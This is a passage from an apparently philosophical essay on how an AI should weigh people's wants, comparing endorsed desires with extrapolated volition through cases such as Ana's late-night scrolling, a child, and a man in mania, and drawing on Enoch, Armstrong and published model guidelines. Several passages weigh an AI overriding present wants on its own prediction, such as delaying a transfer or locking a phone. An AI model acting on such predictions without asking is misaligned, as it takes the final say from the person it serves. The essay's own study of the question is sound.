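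| Earlier endorsements | She has few or none, so the AI may invent them | He may be held to a view he has really given up, and often he has recorded nothing |
| Expected later approval | Her upbringing helps to produce it, so it supports very different upbringings equally well | More than a third of the patients interviewed in the European study did not approve, and a third of all those in the study gave no opinion |
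| Interests | Adults may impose their own idea of a good life | Others may override a refusal that reflects his lasting values |

Mia's interests should probably settle the serious questions, such as medicine and enough sleep. Relying on them is less of an imposition on her than it would be on Daniel, because she has no considered view to override. But adults may stretch the idea of her interests to cover everything they would like her to become. A fairly strict limit would count only what almost any adult would need, whatever her values, and leave much of the rest to Mia. She could then choose the cup, the story and sometimes the cartoon, and her parents would give extra weight to wants connected to something she cares about, like seeing the rabbit. Expected approval is still useful as a warning. If she would resent something under most upbringings, her parents should think again before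 doing it.

For Daniel, the best guide is what he endorsed when he was well, particularly if he said so after a previous episode, when he knew what mania was like. Without that evidence, an AI would have to rely on his interests, but it could limit itself to preventing losses he couldn't reverse. Delaying a large transfer for two days would do him little harm if he turned out to be well and merely excited. Having him detained would do him far more harm, and that decision belongs to people who can examine him and whom he can challenge. The AI should still follow his present wants on everything the illness doesn't put at risk, including what he eats, whom he sees and what music he plays.

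An AI can also avoid much of this uncertainty by asking Daniel during a good year. It could ask which of his wants he regards as symptoms, whom it should call, what it may delay, and how he could cancel the arrangement. It can't do the same with Mia at four, but at ten or eleven she may well have an opinion about her bedtime and be able to explain it.

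## Whether inferring endorsement brings back the counterfactual judgment

When an AI predicts how Ana would answer a question nobody has asked her, it is judging what she would say under conditions that don't hold. The endorsed-desire standard was supposed to avoid a similar judgment, about what an improved version of Ana would want, by relying on what the real Ana thinks of her wants. If the AI has to predict her answers for most of her wants, the standard may have little advantage over extrapolated volition.

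### The objection

1. Under the endorsed-desire standard, an AI should satisfy the wants a person endorses.
2. The standard's advantage over extrapolated volition is that endorsement is an attitude she already has, so nobody has to judge what she would want under conditions that don't hold.
3. She has formed no such attitude toward most of her wants.
4. For those wants, an AI applying the standard has to use what she would say if someone asked.
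5. A claim about what she would say if someone asked is a counterfactual judgment, so for most wants the standard loses its advantage.

The third step is probably true, though the evidence for it is indirect. The fourth is easier to challenge, because an AI might not have to apply the standard to every want, and it could sometimes ask Ana instead of predicting her answer.

The last step treats all counterfactual judgments alike, but some are harmless. When Fred asked for box A because he thought it held the diamond, handing him box B would have relied on the judgment that he would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was. Even an AI that served only present wants would need judgments like this. Extrapolated volition is more worrying because it relies on the conclusions of a very different, hypothetical person, which the real person can't confirm. So it matters how much a counterfactual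 changes Ana and whether she can correct the judgment based on it.

### When the attitude already exists

Suppose Ana decided two summers ago that she was glad to prefer her phone to a book, and she still is. An AI that predicts she would say so if asked is using a counterfactual, but only as evidence of her endorsement. Similarly, a doctor may conclude that a bone is broken because the patient would cry out if anyone pressed on it, but the break doesn't consist in the patient crying out. Ana's endorsement is the approval she formed, and she would still have it if she were too embarrassed to admit it.

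The philosopher David Enoch (2017) makes the same point in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* about people who ask what Jesus would do. They may think that what he would do is a reliable guide to what is right, without thinking that an act is right because he would do it.

If a predicted answer is only evidence of what a person endorses, other evidence can outweigh it. An AI might expect Ana to say no out of embarrassment, and instead trust an old message she sent to a friend. It couldn't set her hypothetical answer aside if that answer were the endorsement itself.

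Enoch describes several patients who need a blood transfusion to survive. One is an unconscious Christian Scientist who is religiously committed to refusing it. Another is unconscious and terrified of needles. Neither would consent if conscious, so a doctor who considered only what they would say would treat them alike. Enoch thinks the doctor may give the anxious patient the transfusion, and that giving it to the Christian Scientist is at least more troubling.

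He argues that idealizing the patients doesn't explain the difference, because we can suppose both would consent if they were rational. Later approval doesn't explain it either, since he thinks the difference would remain even if the Christian Scientist were perfectly happy about the transfusion afterward. He uses Frankfurt's idea to explain it. The Christian Scientist wants to keep her desire to refuse and to act on it, while the anxious patient may wish he were rid of his. Treating her against her commitment is therefore a kind of assault on her self.

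This is a good reason to care about endorsement when it exists, even if the person can't express it at the moment, but it doesn't help when there is no endorsement to find. Enoch concludes that what people would want matters at least sometimes, when they endorse the want. If Ana has no view about wanting to scroll, an AI that predicts she would say yes has predicted only what she would come to think if someone asked.

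### Four conditions for Ana

How much such a prediction should count depends on the conditions it assumes. The table lists four, starting with the one that changes Ana least.

| Condition | What it changes | Who chooses the change | Can the AI check its prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone asks her tonight | Adds a question, but leaves her as tired and as drawn to her phone as before | Whoever words the question | Yes, by asking |
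| Someone asks her when she is rested | Also removes her tiredness and perhaps the urge to scroll | Whoever decides that rest produces a better answer, possibly Ana | Yes, by waiting until Sunday afternoon |
| Someone asks her after she has seen her usage | Also adds facts about how long she scrolls | Whoever selects and presents the figures | Yes, by showing her |
| She is fully extrapolated | Gives her far more knowledge, faster thinking and better self-control, and makes her more the person she wishes she were | Mostly the AI's designers | No |

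Asking Ana tonight assumes very little, since nobody corrects her beliefs, mood or character. Asking her when she is rested changes more, but she is rested at some point in most weeks without anyone's help. Waiting until then still favors her judgment during the day over her judgment at midnight, which not everyone would accept.

Seeing her usage seems a larger change because someone has to choose which figures she sees. Suppose she scrolls for 90 minutes a night. The AI could truthfully tell her that this adds up to 547 hours a year, or 34 waking days of 16 hours each. It could just as truthfully say that she spends less than a tenth of her waking day scrolling. She would probably judge herself more harshly after hearing the first. Franklin and colleagues note that people often resolve conflicts between their preferences inconsistently, depending on their circumstances, their company and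 how someone presents the issue.

The biggest difference is between Ana seeing her usage and full extrapolation. The first three conditions could all come about this week, and if the AI predicts that Ana would say yes, she can prove it wrong by saying no. Nobody can produce the extrapolated Ana, so if the real Ana objected to a conclusion about her, the AI's designers could always reply that she would agree if she had a little more self-control. So although a prediction about what she would say tonight is a counterfactual judgment, it keeps much of what made the endorsed-desire standard attractive.

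Ana could also choose the condition herself. Franklin and colleagues point out that people have "preference-change preferences", or preferences about how their preferences form. Ana might be happy for an AI to show her the figures on a Sunday but resent it if the AI waited for a morning when she felt terrible. The AI could ask her when and how she would like to think about her habits. She may never have considered that either, but her answer would apply to many wants at once.

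### Many small hypotheticals

Stuart Armstrong, who helped prove that behavior alone can't reveal preferences, has proposed a way for an AI to use small counterfactuals systematically. He begins his post *One-step hypothetical preferences* by observing that people have few of their preferences in mind at any moment. While writing the post, he wasn't thinking about his taste in music, but he could have answered a question about it immediately. He compares this to translators' knowledge, much of which they can't recall until they see a sentence to translate.

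In Armstrong's proposal, a hypothetical is a short intervention that makes someone consider a subject, such as a friend's question, an email or something on a television in the background. The person pictures a situation and judges one outcome better than another. She doesn't have to tell anyone. In simplified form,

h → (m, J)

Here h is the intervention, m is the mental model Ana uses to picture the situation, and J is her judgment within that model. J(x, y) is positive if she considers x better than y, and its size shows how strong her preference is. "Is your sister still sending you those clips?" might make Ana picture scrolling as something she shares with her sister, while "You look tired" might make her picture it as lost sleep.

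The AI would estimate her reactions to a vast number of possible interventions without carrying them out. Armstrong wants each intervention to be short, and to be the first in a limited period such as a week, so that the AI captures a nearly unprepared reaction. These limits also give the AI less power to change her values while it is meant to be learning them.

Some of these interventions would raise subjects the person has never considered, such as an unfamiliar thought experiment. Armstrong calls these one-step hypotheticals. They show her something new without making her smarter. He describes this as "the very first tentative step of CEV" (coherent extrapolated volition), so he accepts that the method is a kind of extrapolation, though a very small one.

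A commenter asked Armstrong whether the hypotheticals would reveal hidden preferences or force people to make choices that could have gone either way. He expected a bit of both. He thought the answers would sometimes contradict each other, depending on phrasing and timing, and more often than answers to familiar questions do. But he didn't expect the answers to be random, and he thought the pattern of contradictions would be informative.

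Some contradictions are only apparent. Another commenter imagined someone who prefers an apple today and an orange tomorrow, and the reply was that her preference depends on the circumstances. Likewise, Ana might be glad to want her videos after a hard day but not on the night before an early train. This explanation doesn't work as well when the contradiction comes from how the questions are worded, because it would be odd to say that she endorses the want when a question mentions her sister and disowns it when a question mentions sleep.

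The following invented answers show why the AI can't simply go with the majority.

| What the question mentions | Asked at half past midnight | Asked on Sunday afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Only the videos | Glad to want them | Not glad |
| The jokes she shares with her sister | Glad | Glad |
| How much she sleeps | Glad | Not glad |

Ana is glad in four cases out of six. Suppose the AI adds a question about her eyesight and one about her work the next day, and she would answer "not glad" to each at both times. She is then glad in only four cases out of ten, so the majority changes to "not glad" even though nothing about Ana has changed. Deciding which questions to include and how much weight to give each one requires another normative assumption.

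A more cautious AI would rely on Ana's hypothetical answers only when nearly all of them agree. If she would say she was glad in response to 95 of 100 reasonable questions, who chose the questions would matter much less. If she would say so in response to only 55, the AI should conclude that she has no settled view, which is useful to know but doesn't justify acting as though she had one.

### When the question changes the attitude

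In 1978 the philosopher Robert Shope described an error he called the conditional fallacy. People sometimes explain how things are by saying what would happen under some condition. The explanation can give the wrong answer if the condition would change what is being explained.

For example, one account of ability holds that a person can do whatever she would succeed in doing if she chose to. Someone may be so afraid of spiders that she can't bring herself to choose to touch one. If she did choose to, she would succeed, because her hand works, but she would also no longer be so afraid. The account therefore implies that she can touch a spider now, which is false.

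We could make a similar mistake if we judge whether Ana endorses her want by whether she would say yes if asked. Suppose she is pleased to have one hour a day that nobody evaluates, including her. The question would make her evaluate it, and the hour might then feel like one more thing to do well. She might sincerely say that she isn't glad to want it, but she would be describing the evening after the question had spoiled it.

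By this definition, the AI would also almost never conclude that Ana has no attitude, because the question itself would usually give her one.

Idealizing the person further can make the problem worse. An Ana with perfect self-control could put the phone down after one video, so she might see nothing wrong with wanting to watch one. This doesn't tell us how the real Ana should regard a want that regularly keeps her up until 1 a.m. Philosophers have tried to repair such accounts by asking what the improved person would advise the actual person to want. That helps here, because an adviser would know that Ana can't stop after one video. But critics argue that these accounts are open to a closely related error. Even good advice isn't the same as Ana's own attitude, and she might reject it.

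The conditional fallacy is a serious problem for the view that endorsing a want just means being ready to say yes if asked. It is less serious for an AI that treats a predicted answer as evidence of endorsement, because the AI can give less weight to answers that the question itself would produce.

### When a hypothetical yes is good enough

Ana's predicted answer might still matter even if it isn't an endorsement. Enoch raises the same question about hypothetical consent. Most of us think a doctor may give blood to an unconscious patient who would have agreed to it, even though consenting is something a person does and this patient hasn't done it. Enoch compares relying on hypothetical consent to telling a thirsty person that there would have been water under other conditions.

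His solution is to ask why we care about the actual thing. We may replace it with a hypothetical version only if that version serves the same purpose. Hypothetical water, for example, can't replace actual water because it doesn't quench anyone's thirst.

Enoch's test is useful here, although he wasn't writing about AI. One reason to rely on Ana's actual attitudes was that she could correct anyone who got them wrong. She can also correct a prediction of what she would say tonight, if the AI shows it to her. Another reason was that nobody had to design a better version of her, and predicting tonight's answer requires almost no such design. A fully extrapolated answer does require it, and Ana can't correct that answer.

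Enoch also considers an argument that hypothetical consent adds nothing. Suppose a transfusion is acceptable because the patient would have consented, and she would have consented because she wants to live and loves her family. Then her wish to live and her love for her family seem to make the transfusion acceptable on their own. Similarly, if Ana would endorse scrolling because it relaxes her, the fact that it relaxes her is already a reason to help her scroll.

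He answers with an analogy from chemistry. Different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If any of them would have had the same biological effect, solubility explains the effect better than one particular structure does. Similarly, a patient might agree to a transfusion out of love of life, fear of death or a desire to finish a philosophy paper. If any of these reasons would allow the doctor to go ahead, what matters is that she would agree.

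Enoch thinks this answer may work if we imagine the patient conscious or well informed, but may not if we imagine her rational, because asking what a rational person would agree to can amount to asking what there is good reason to do. So the more we idealize Ana, the more a claim about what she would endorse becomes a claim about what is good for her. The Massachusetts court did something like this when it tried to imagine what a competent Saikewicz would have chosen and ended up basing its decision on his interests.

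Enoch distinguishes two concerns behind respect for autonomy. One, which he calls nonalienation, is that a person's life should fit her deep commitments. The other, sovereignty, is that she should have the final say. He argues that hypothetical consent can satisfy the first but not the second.

Suppose Ana has written for years about how much she values rest and how little she cares about productivity. An AI that finds her a good video respects those commitments, even if she has never considered whether she wants to want videos. But if it locks her phone because it predicts she would agree on reflection, it takes the final say away from her. Enoch doesn't think hypothetical consent can always replace actual consent. His clearest case is sex, where no claim about what a person would have said can justify ignoring her refusal.

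Small favors are easier to justify. Enoch mentions Tom Dougherty's suggestion that we may gently touch a sleeping train passenger to wake him at the last stop, because he would very probably agree. In such cases, the prediction that someone would agree may be no more than evidence that they won't mind. Choosing Ana's next video is much more like waking the passenger than like locking her phone.

### Using a prediction as a reason to check

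OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on October 29, 2026. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of a user's intentions and preferences. OpenAI therefore expects its models to infer some preferences that users haven't stated.

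The Spec also limits what a model may do with such inferences, in a passage Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI writes that a model shouldn't follow instructions only literally, but that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. A model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately. These conditions are close to those of asking Ana when she is rested or has seen her usage.

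In OpenAI's example, a user might on reflection regret sending an angry email, and the model can help her think about that. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

Most counterfactual judgments about endorsement seem best used to decide what information to offer someone. If an AI predicts that Ana would disown her scrolling after seeing how much time she spends on it, it can offer to show her the figures. If the prediction is wrong, the offer takes only a moment of her attention, whereas an AI that acted directly on the prediction might lock her phone for a month.

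The email is an easy case, though, because the user is present and one question can prevent a mistake that she can't undo. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have such obvious answers that they don't teach a model what to do in difficult ones. Ana's want comes back every night, so the AI also has to decide whether a question is worth the interruption. A simple rule is to ask if

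n × p × L > c

where n is the number of evenings her answer would cover, p is the probability that the AI is currently doing the wrong thing, L is the cost to her of each wrong evening, and c is the cost of interrupting her. Suppose p is 0.45, L is 1 and c is 10. For one evening, the expected benefit is 0.45, so the AI shouldn't ask. For a month of evenings it is 13.5, so it should. The rule is crude, because someone still has to judge what a wrong evening costs her, but it explains why the AI might reasonably ask about her evenings in general without asking about each video.

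Checking with Ana can also steer her. If the AI asks only about wants it expects her to disown, it will ask a lot about her phone and never about the work email she answers at ten at night. Each question might be fair, but together they would suggest that her phone is the problem. It would help if the AI sometimes asked about wants it expected her to endorse.

Anthropic's guidance gives the counterfactual a larger role. The company published a constitution for its model Claude on January 22, 2026, which *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls a crucial part of the training process. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude may let people depend on it in ways they "would endorse on reflection". For example, a user who needs some code may not want to learn how to write it.

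Askell and Carlsmith say this changes if the person has said that she wants to improve her own abilities, or if Claude can "reasonably infer" that depending on it isn't in her interest. For example, if someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support.

Under this test, whether a person's reliance is acceptable depends on whether she would endorse it on reflection, and Claude can judge this without asking her. The test doesn't specify how much reflection to imagine, though she might give one answer after a minute and another after a year. The exception also refers to the person's interests, which can differ from what she would endorse. A man might think it over and endorse letting Claude plan all his meals, but still be better off learning to cook.

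Askell and Carlsmith restrict such inferences. They write that Claude shouldn't assume too much about what a user "really" wants, should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and should respect users' right to make decisions within their own lives. But they also consider it a fault to ask unnecessary questions during simple tasks. They point out that people have background preferences they might not mention even if asked about their goals, such as a programmer's wish to keep using the same programming language. An AI that relied entirely on what people would say could miss these preferences.

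The two companies' rules conflict less than their wording suggests. Anthropic's test is mainly about how much reliance Claude should encourage, and Claude has to behave in some way before anyone has told it how much they want. OpenAI's rule is about acting on a prediction as if the user had already decided. An AI serving Ana could follow both by leaving autoplay off if it judged that she wouldn't endorse it on reflection, and asking her before limiting how long she may watch. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge, though, that Claude's behavior may not always match the constitution.

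### Wants she has never judged

On one version of the endorsed-desire standard, an AI serves a person's wants unless she disowns them, so it doesn't have to predict her attitude toward every want. If Ana is thirsty and has no view about her thirst, she doesn't disown it, and the AI can tell her where to find water without working out whether she would endorse the thirst.

For most wants, this standard gives the same result as serving present wants. The difference is clearest when someone disowns a want. An AI that served present wants would help Frankfurt's unwilling addict find his drug, while an AI following this standard would help him avoid it. The standard can also help when wants conflict. If Ana endorses her wish to read and has no view about her wish to scroll, the AI has some reason to favor reading, unless she barely cares about reading and badly wants to scroll.

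The standard also keeps the AI from mistaking silence for approval. If the AI is serving one of Ana's wants by default, it should be ready to ask her about it if the downsides grow, and to stop as soon as she objects. It shouldn't tell her that she has chosen her late nights, because as far as it knows she has never considered them.

This kind of default favors whoever shaped the want. A video company benefits if its users never ask whether they are glad to want more videos, and Ana's taste for silly clips may have come from a year of recommendations. It would be reasonable to give less weight to a want that the AI or its maker had strengthened for its own benefit. But that requires judging what Ana would have wanted without the feed. This is another counterfactual judgment, though it is about the feed's effect on her and doesn't require imagining an improved Ana.

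A critic might also object that the default of serving unjudged wants depends on a counterfactual, because we are entitled to it only if people would agree to it when asked. But the AI can ask them. It could say to Ana, "When I don't know how you feel about something you want, should I just help?" Her answer would be a real higher-order attitude that covered thousands of wants, so the AI wouldn't have to predict her view of each one. She could also make exceptions, such as anything that keeps her awake after 1 a.m.

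She might answer carelessly, and she can't foresee every want her answer would cover. The AI should therefore still ask about wants that turn out to have significant downsides. Her four-year-old niece Mia can't give a general answer, so adults have to choose the default for her and justify it by her interests.
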